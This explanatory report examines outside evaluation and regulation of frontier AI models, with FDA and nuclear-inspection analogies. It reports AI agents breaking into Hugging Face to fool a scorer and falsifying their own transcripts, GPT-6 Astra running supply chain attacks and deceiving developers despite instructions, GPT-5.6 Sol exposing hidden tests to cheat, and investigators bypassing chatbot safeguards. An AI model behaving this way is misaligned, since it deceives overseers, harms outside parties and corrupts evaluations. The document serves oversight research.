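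OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The investigators didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They also couldn't run experiments on the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

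The original plan allowed only two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to clarify the data and then to fill gaps in it, and the report changed considerably each time. The three investigators were skilled and had unusually good access, but after four days on site they still thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

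#### What OpenAI had already shown

OpenAI had itself established the most important fact, that its own agents carried out the attack. In late July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it reported that they had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. In METR's view, however, many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution, and they seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Securing the answers better therefore wouldn't have removed the agents' reason to attack.

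The outside report also gave a much better idea of the scale of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 agents with the earlier belief that one or two were involved.

But OpenAI's own disclosures went further in other respects. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, it said agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the period METR studied. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, places the start of their work a week before that talk. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as METR's, drew partly on METR's work, so nobody can cleanly separate what each would have found alone. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report and didn't check its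 claims.

#### Evidence that the agents had altered

METR found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read these, so they developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. All the falsifications METR noticed were small trials, but it couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

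Volkswagen's software changed how the car behaved during a test but didn't tamper with the laboratory's instruments. AI agents might be able to alter the logs of their own behavior, so an evaluator who asks a developer for raw logs may need to check them against a second record that the agents couldn't reach, even if everyone at the company is honest.

### The institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests and gave the model a security test in a simulated environment where some software was out of bounds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack on out-of-bounds software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a supply chain attack, the attacker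 tampers with software that others will install. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing correct security reviews.

Some of the attacks may have resulted from confusion. Astra often asked for permission first, and it sometimes treated the automatic reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval. But ambiguous instructions can't explain all of the attacks, because Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. AISI considered the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation, though it thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside one.

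By contrast, OpenAI's self-assessment, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, states that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be true because an average over many ordinary tasks can improve while one dangerous behaviour gets worse. AISI found such a behaviour by looking for it.

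OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and AISI published its result on 28 September. Between those dates, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The dates don't show whether AISI's test prompted the warning.

OpenAI's own staff reported a more alarming result on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability than the security company Irregular did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system, which led the company to rate it "critical", the highest level in its framework. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model improved a great deal on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the "elite" category. The two companies used different targets, so Irregular's tests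 weren't necessarily worse, but the results count against any simple rule that outside evaluators find more than developers do.

A developer's admission that its model is dangerous is usually convincing, because it brings restrictions and bad publicity. Admitting that a model can hack is a partial exception, since it also advertises how capable the product is. AISI added the finding that Astra lied to software developers, which OpenAI had less to gain from reporting.

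### Tests of products already on sale

Outsiders can sometimes test a model without the developer's cooperation. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they randomly assigned two of the services to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. Safeguards triggered on all four, but the investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

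The GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans largely viable. It agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few to reach statistical significance or to compare the services. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* adds that some outputs contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps. The developers already knew that people could sometimes bypass their safeguards, and the GAO added evidence that its investigators could do so within hours on publicly available services.

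OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. This was sensible, but nobody outside the company verified the results, so the follow-up to an outside evaluation was a self-assessment.

Outsiders can also compare developers with one another. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models cheated to get a good score at rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers can't see such a gap when a developer reports only its own model's score. Gray Swan built 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which is a possible conflict of interest, though Nvidia's open models were among the worst performers.

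### How companies responded

Finding a danger is useful mainly if someone acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues looked for public evidence of what outside evaluations had led to. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings in several steps.

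| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide which findings might be safety hazards. This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the 211 findings as concerns only its critics share. The researchers also fixed their criteria for significant risk in advance, so they couldn't adjust them after seeing which findings companies had ignored.

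A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings received such a response. Governments did little more, taking up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, with binding action in only one case.

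#### Why silence doesn't prove inaction

The 86% figure reflects a lack of public evidence, and companies may have acted on some of those findings without leaving public evidence that they did. A developer may fix a weakness quietly because an announcement would tell attackers where to look. It may announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who showed the need for it, or fix a problem before the evaluator's report comes out. Or it may have good reason to change nothing, for example because an existing safeguard already deals with the danger. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" also takes judgement, and a developer might disagree with the researchers about what a finding called for.

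For companies to have responded properly to at least half of the 179 findings, they would have needed to do so without documenting it in 65 of the remaining 154 cases, or about 42%. That is possible, particularly for security flaws, but it would mean outsiders can't tell which companies acted, which is a serious failing in itself.

An announced response may also be inadequate. A company can satisfy the study's definition by describing a new filter and crediting the evaluator, even if the filter doesn't work. Evaluators would have to repeat the original test to find out whether the filter works.

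OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, they could take over the computer it was using in about half of their attempts. OpenAI credited the testers and presented the case as an example of outside work improving security.

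This account comes from OpenAI, which presumably chose a success. The problem was also unusually easy to respond to, because software companies have decades of practice fixing security holes. Nobody has a comparable procedure for a model that attacks software outside its task.

### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (December 2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but can't establish an upper limit, because someone with better tools or a cleverer prompt might get the model to succeed at a task it had failed. They also doubted that evaluations could reliably forecast the abilities of future models or robustly assess the risks of autonomous systems. They concluded that evaluations are useful but shouldn't be the main way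 of ensuring safety.

Statistics can help a little. If a model behaves well in n independent runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate in such runs is below roughly

3 / n

After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be almost 3%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks, it might fail in nearly 30,000 of them. More runs would lower that upper limit, but the calculation holds only if the test resembles real use and the model doesn't recognise it. Volkswagen's diesel cars could have passed a thousand laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the tests and turned on the full emissions controls.

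Outside evaluation has changed a lot since 2024, partly because models have become more dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart asked how anyone could prove that a model lacked a dangerous ability. OpenAI has said that Astra does have dangerous hacking abilities, so the relevant questions for hacking are whether safeguards keep people from using them and whether the model stays within its instructions. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to analyse whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. This approach can support a claim of safety even when a model is highly capable, but the claim then depends on how well the monitoring works.

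Evaluators have also improved their methods. AISI has tried ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Evaluators can now study real incidents as well as simulated ones, and in its work on Astra, AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing a new model.

Outside evaluation still can't reveal everything a model can do. AISI described its Zero Energy result as a minimum and called spotting entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question. But a regulator doesn't need a complete picture of a model to act on dangerous behavior that has already occurred. Most findings in the Belfer study should describe such behavior, since the researchers selected adverse ones. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is therefore a very strong argument against treating a clean report as proof of safety, but a weak one against acting on a bad report.

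### Who has to prove what

A different objection is that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. If a developer may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, the public, or an institute acting for it, has to find the danger with less money, time and knowledge of the model than the developer has. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators face extremely short deadlines and that the practice relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Dunlop had the same worry about Britain's institute in 2023.

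Anthropic questioned whether the tests in the GAO report had shown that AI gave an attacker any advantage over ordinary internet searches. This was a fair scientific point, and the GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. Anthropic could run this comparison more easily than the GAO could, but a developer has little reason to produce evidence if its absence counts in the developer's favour.

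Testing can be used whether developers must show that a model is safe or evaluators must show that it is dangerous. Drug companies, for example, run trials and have to make their case to the FDA, which examines the results, before they can sell a drug. An AI developer could do something similar with a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular context. AISI has published a template for the part that argues a model can't carry out cyberattacks. Outside evaluators would then look for flaws in the developer's argument instead of having to show that the model is dangerous.

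This answers the objection only if somebody decides how much proof is enough. A developer can't prove that its model will never do harm, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart gave, so a rule that required certainty would ban every model, while one that required only a "reasonable" argument might ban none. The FDA avoids this problem by weighing a drug's benefits against its known risks, using trial standards that took decades to develop. Moving the burden of proof to developers would be fairer than the present arrangement, but it would make the lack of a set standard of proof a bigger problem.

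### Better findings or better follow-up

The quality of outside findings is uneven, and the Belfer study wasn't designed to measure it. Some of the 154 findings without a public response may have come from poor tests that companies were right to disregard. Evaluators work under short deadlines, use simulations that models may recognise, and sometimes misconfigure a router. Better access and methods would help, especially for anyone who wants to conclude that a model is safe.

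When outside evaluations find a danger, though, the follow-up is weaker than the evidence. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT Agent and AISI's supply chain result were all precise enough for a developer to investigate, but no general rule required the developer to respond. Casper and colleagues mainly found that companies gave no specific public response to adverse findings. If companies had publicly disputed most of those findings, the quality of the evidence would be the obvious thing to fix.

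The Volkswagen case took a similar course. The West Virginia researchers published their measurements in 2014, and Volkswagen responded with a recall that it said would fix the problem. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its next year's diesel models, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The university's evidence had been good from the start, but getting an honest answer took a public body that could repeat the tests and withhold approval.

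Casper and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on industries such as food, drugs and transport. Under a modest version, a developer would have a fixed period to say what it had changed because of a significant finding, or why it had changed nothing. The evaluator could then repeat the test. Developers could give the details of a security fix to a regulator in confidence. This wouldn't require agreeing on a pass mark first, and it would soon show how often developers had fixed the problem in the 154 cases where they said nothing.

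## What examining the evidence directly involves

Stein and Dunlop based their model of direct examination on the FDA, which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the United States. The agency approves a trial's design beforehand, receives the data along with the conclusions, and can inspect records and sites, so it doesn't rely on the company's own account of the trial. It also keeps monitoring the product once it is on sale.

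### A medical device from design to hospital

The Ada Lovelace Institute's paper illustrates this process with hypothetical software that recognises a suitable vein in an image and guides a robotic arm to take blood. The software falls into Class III, the FDA's category for devices that could cause severe harm.

While building the device, the company records its data, algorithms and internal tests in a quality management system, a set of procedures and documents that the FDA can check later. In the example, the company then proposes an observational trial instead of a randomized one, with 50 patients at each of 15 facilities. It hopes to show that the software is 98% accurate and shortens waiting times.

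The trial can't begin until the FDA has approved this protocol, including the endpoints, the outcomes used to determine whether the device works. Agreeing on them early stops the company from choosing an easier target after it has seen the data. It also lets FDA staff judge whether the trial could produce useful results. For example, if the software succeeded with 735 of the 750 patients, the margin of error would be about one percentage point.

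After the trial, specialists at the FDA review the data themselves. They can inspect the company's records, visit its sites, ask for more evidence, and consult a committee of outside experts if the technology is new to them.

In this example, once hospitals start using the device, the FDA examines a 1% sample of patient data every six months and interviews patients and staff at a randomly chosen facility. After a report of a safety incident, the FDA inspects the company's facilities and internal emails. The company can update the software within limits it agreed with the FDA but needs new approval for a new use.

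The public sees much less than the FDA does, because the agency publishes only a summary of the evidence when it approves a product. Deep access doesn't prevent every serious mistake. Stein and Dunlop cite an article on how the FDA's failures contributed to the opioid crisis, and note that the agency sometimes depends on industry for expertise in new fields.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

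FDA inspectors make periodic visits, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They have an office on site and can go wherever the plant's employees can, under the same security and radiation rules. The operator is not allowed to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. An inspector can therefore watch a repair instead of reading about it afterwards. The commission normally moves inspectors to another plant within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

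Inspectors stationed permanently at a site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole roughly 15 centimetres deep into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors were working at the plant. Both the operator and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had failed to follow up on warning signs, including filters that kept clogging with rust.

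### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A medical device has a defined use, so the FDA knows what to test and on whom. The blood-drawing software only has to find veins. Customers may use a frontier model to draft a contract, run a laboratory or attack a network, and its developer can't list every possible use in advance. Stein and Dunlop accept that the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts and that its methods might miss a model's unexpected abilities. They suggest exploratory tests and closer monitoring after release.

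A regulator could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on a separate protocol for each known danger. The cyberattack protocol might specify the number of exercises, the tools, the computing budget, and the score at which the developer has to add safeguards. A good result would then support a claim about cyberattacks but not about biological weapons. The regulator would still have no protocol for dangers that nobody had foreseen.

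Another difference is that a drug does no harm until somebody takes it, whereas a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the attack did happen during OpenAI's own tests.

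A company needs the FDA's permission before it first tests a new drug on people and again before it sells the drug. An AI regulator could likewise examine the safety evidence before a developer connects a new model to the internet or gives it to its own staff.

### What access to the model can confirm

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator gets.

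Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but much weaker for confirming that it can't or won't. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would need to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

The paper counts the model's written-out reasoning as part of black-box access, although others treat it as one of the internals. This reasoning can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because it deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading such reasoning, and warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in readable text, which would remove this evidence.

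With grey-box access, an evaluator may see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. If the dangerous answer is short, she can calculate its probability from a single query instead of asking 30,000 times. This works less well for a long cyberattack, because a model could carry it out in too many ways for her to add up all their probabilities. She may also be able to fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples she chooses. If a little extra training brings back a hacking skill, the developer had suppressed the skill without removing it.

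White-box access lets an evaluator study and alter the numbers inside a model as it runs. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need this because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. In principle, the model's internals might show signs of deception even when its answers look harmless. But a pattern that appears when a model lies may also appear when it writes fiction, so evaluators need to check such findings against the model's behaviour.

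The case for white-box access comes mainly from open models, whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access* reported that no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. Ten months later, Goodfire agreed to analyse model internals at OpenAI, which is a step toward such access.

### What records and people can confirm

Testing the model can't settle claims about the developer's conduct. Each kind of record can confirm something the model's answers can't, but each also leaves a question open.

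| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test logs | The developer reported its scores accurately | The test measured the real danger |
| Training records | The developer removed certain material or didn't reward certain behaviour | The model didn't learn the same thing another way |
| Incident records | A known incident happened as the developer described it | Monitoring caught every incident |
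| Details of safeguards | A filter exists and stops the attacks that evaluators tried | Nobody will find a way around it |
| Staff interviews | Employees know a procedure and say they follow it | Anything they don't know or won't say |

The level of detail in a record matters as much as its type. A developer that says it removed texts about dangerous viruses from its training data could give an evaluator a list of excluded subjects, figures for how much dangerous material got through the filters, or a way to search the data. Only the search lets the evaluator look for texts that the developer missed. Even if the search finds none, the model may have learned the same things by combining information from ordinary biology papers.

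Evaluators also need details about safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings would still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the filter's mistakes are independent of one another. An evaluator who knows only that the developer has a filter can't calculate this risk. She needs the filter's error rates, and preferably the filter itself.

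OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz credited the companies for disclosing this, but pointed out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Access to incident records would let outsiders verify a disclosed incident, though it would help them discover others only if the developer's monitoring had recorded them.

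Evaluators also need time to use what they receive. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with a week and a thousand pages of internal documents may learn less than one with a month and fifty pages. More information can't fully replace deeper access to the model. Even with the whole training dataset, an evaluator who can only query the model might be unable to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

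*Expanding External Access* combines these elements into three access levels:

- AL1 consists of black-box access and limited information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 adds grey-box access, including fine-tuning, and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. It might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- AL3 adds white-box access and the developer's full test reports and transcripts. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

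The paper describes AL2 as clearly feasible for developers because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably address any that remain. The levels are based on public information about current practice, so some evaluators may have had more access than the paper reports.

### How much confidence an audit can give

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. That confidence depends partly on the auditors' access level, meaning what they may see, but also on how long they work, how they check what the company gives them, and how independent they are.

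| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
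| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

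The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and use statistical fingerprints to check that customers are getting the model the auditors examined. But they assume the company isn't trying to deceive them. A regulator's powers matter most when a company has something to hide, so a regulator can't always make that assumption.

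Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible in January 2026, and the dates in the table depended on large investments starting soon. The levels are infeasible partly because an auditor can rule out a secret training run only by accounting for the work of all the company's chips, which is technically difficult. AAL-4 would even involve destroying samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think this might be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

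"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which gives a team roughly the access an employee has, goes beyond AAL-1 and shares some features of AAL-3. But METR can't see the models' architecture, so it lacks the white-box access that AAL-3 requires.

Two of their other suggestions would be useful at any level. An audit's conclusion should lapse when the company makes an important change, such as giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter. If a company withholds something without a good reason, auditors should count this against it, as financial auditors do.

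The levels combine several things that can vary separately into a single number, so an evaluator with excellent access but only three weeks to use it doesn't fit neatly anywhere on the scale. Readers would still need to know what the auditors saw, how long they had, and what they had to take on trust.

### One model and three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses them to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

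METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it included code that revealed the hidden tests in its draft submissions, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended heavily on how METR scored these runs.

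| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how much the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Judging from these tasks alone, its time horizon would be below 16 hours under the first rule, exactly 16 hours under the second and above 16 hours under the third.

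The highest estimate is also the least reliable, because the longest tasks take about a day. When the model seems to succeed at most of them, METR has to extrapolate far beyond its data to estimate where the success rate would fall to 50%.

#### What one figure would hide

A regulator who received only the 11.3-hour figure would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while one who received only the 270-hour figure would think it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Neither would know how uncertain the estimate was or how much it depended on the scoring rule.

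Both would also miss the cheating, which may matter more for safety than the time horizon does. A model that breaks the rules to find hidden answers during a test might also break them when it works inside a company's network.

None of the scoring rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have managed the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

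#### What a regulator would need

To recalculate all three figures, a regulator would need the human completion time for every task, the outcome of every run, METR's record of which runs involved cheating, and the code that fits the curve, but not the AI model itself.

To check whether METR had identified the cheating correctly, the regulator would also need METR's definition of cheating and the full transcripts, including the model's reasoning. Any run with undetected cheating would otherwise count as an honest success.

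METR also believed that the wording of the instructions could affect how often models cheat. To test this, a regulator would have to rerun the tasks with different instructions, keeping the model version, tools and computing budget the same. It might find that clearer instructions reduced the cheating, which would be useful to know before deciding how dangerous the model was.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but it means an outside evaluator's conclusion rested partly on self-assessment. A regulator examining the evidence directly would want the logs behind OpenAI's scores too.

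OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information. But it says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### From access to evidence

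METR had access to the model, a version without safeguards and the raw reasoning, but still couldn't measure the model's time horizon reliably. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) fits this case. Access gives an evaluator material, which becomes evidence only when someone has compared it with a definite claim.

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Companies often use high scores on it to support inflated claims about reasoning, although a high score mainly shows that a model can answer questions of that kind.

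The same questions help in assessing the claim that a model "cannot give serious help with a cyberattack". If the developer tested the model on 40 short exercises with a limited computing budget, the result supports a claim only about short exercises on that budget. A regulator with full access to the logs could confirm every score without learning whether the model could help with a month-long attack on a hospital. The regulator would do better to decide in advance what "serious help" means and what result would disprove the claim, as the FDA does with clinical trial endpoints.

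But agreeing on the details of a test beforehand can make its results less reliable. Gasser (2026) argues in *AI's Measurement Trap* that once developers and their models learn what evaluators look for, the models behave to fit the test and may behave quite differently in use. The FDA can share its trial protocols safely because a patient's veins don't change in response to them. An AI regulator could agree with the developer on the subject of the test, the amount of effort and the threshold, but keep the exercises secret.

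### Giving access without leaks

A secure arrangement therefore has to protect both the evaluator's tests from the developer and the developer's secrets from everyone else. No existing method does both well for every kind of evidence.

The simplest arrangement is a reading room, where an evaluator reads sensitive documents on the developer's premises, using a computer that prevents her from copying them. Companies discussing a merger do something similar when they let a "clean team" read confidential files and keep its members out of related business decisions. *Expanding External Access* lists further precautions from other industries, such as using temporary accounts, limiting each person's access to what her work requires, and recording which files she opens.

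These precautions prevent copying, but people can remember what they read. An evaluator who works with several developers may pass useful ideas from one to another without meaning to. The record of opened files also shows the developer what she is interested in, which could help a dishonest developer decide what to hide. A regulator could reduce this problem by requesting more files than it needs.

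Security clearances are meant to keep the wrong people from getting access. A background check makes sense for someone who will see details of a pathogen or a classified test. But checks take time, and export controls may bar foreign experts from seeing some material, which is a serious loss when few people have the necessary skills. Clearances also do little to prevent honest mistakes.

The developer can keep the model's weights on its own servers and let evaluators study the internals through a controlled connection, so evaluators never hold a copy that could be stolen. The model's outputs can still reveal secrets, and researchers have used the word probabilities from commercial models to work out hidden details of their design. Because the developer runs the servers, it may also be able to watch the evaluators' tests.

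A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. The developer loads its model, the evaluator loads her tests, and only the results they have agreed on come out. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The method also requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

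Zero-knowledge proofs could go further, because they allow someone to prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the information that went into it. A developer might use one to prove that a particular model achieved a particular score while keeping the model's weights secret. These proofs still require too much computation for reliable use on a large scale.

Enclaves and proofs can show that the agreed test ran correctly on the model the developer supplied, but not that this is the model the developer actually uses. Faster computers won't remove that limit. Auditors would have to establish separately that the models match, for example with the statistical fingerprints that AAL-2 includes.

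Enclaves also return results only for questions that people thought to ask beforehand. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed three visits to learn what "PHASEONE" meant, and they could not have learned it from an enclave that returned only totals. Enclaves suit a regulator that wants to repeat a known test on each new model without revealing the exercises. To investigate an incident, a regulator's staff need to read the original records and follow up on whatever they find.

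## The legal powers a regulator needs, and those the EU has

METR's investigators could read OpenAI's original records of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had invited them, and OpenAI chose which dates they studied. A regulator needs the legal power to demand records that a developer would rather not share.

### Nine powers

Direct examination depends on nine legal powers:

- To demand documents. A score of 3 out of 40 means little without the logs, the scoring rules and the developer's own threshold.
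- To obtain access to the model. Documents show how the model did in the developer's tests, but not how it would do in a test the developer never ran.
- To order tests. Some tests need computing power or internal tools that only the developer has.
- To enter premises. TÜV Rheinland read the documents PIP had prepared for it, while the evidence of fraud lay in purchase records it never inspected.
- To question staff. An engineer may know about a failed test that nobody wrote down.
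- To appoint outside experts. Few regulators employ people who can judge both a virology test and an attack on a computer network.
- To keep what it learns confidential. Developers have good reason to resist a regulator that might leak a trade secret or a working attack.
- To punish false or withheld information. Without penalties, a developer that lies to the regulator risks little more than embarrassment.
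- To restrict or stop a release. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its next diesel models.

If a developer is honest, a regulator can do most of its work with documents, access to the model and a few experts. The powers to enter premises and question staff matter most when a developer may be hiding something, because a regulator can only request records that it knows or suspects exist.

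### A power to look and a duty to prove

A country could give its regulator all nine powers and still let developers release models without anyone's permission. These powers let the regulator collect evidence and act if it finds a danger. A country that also wanted developers to prove safety before release would need a separate rule keeping each model off the market until the regulator accepted the developer's evidence, as is required for new drugs.

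The difference between a power to inspect and a duty to prove safety matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model solved 9 of 40 hacking exercises, and the regulator's staff can't agree on whether that makes it dangerous. If the regulator can only inspect the model, it stays on sale while they argue. If the developer must prove the model is safe, it has to run more tests or add safeguards before it can sell it. A staff shortage means some models go unexamined when the regulator only has a power to inspect, but it delays their release when developers must prove safety first.

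The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, falls between the two. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. But a developer doesn't need approval from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to release a model.

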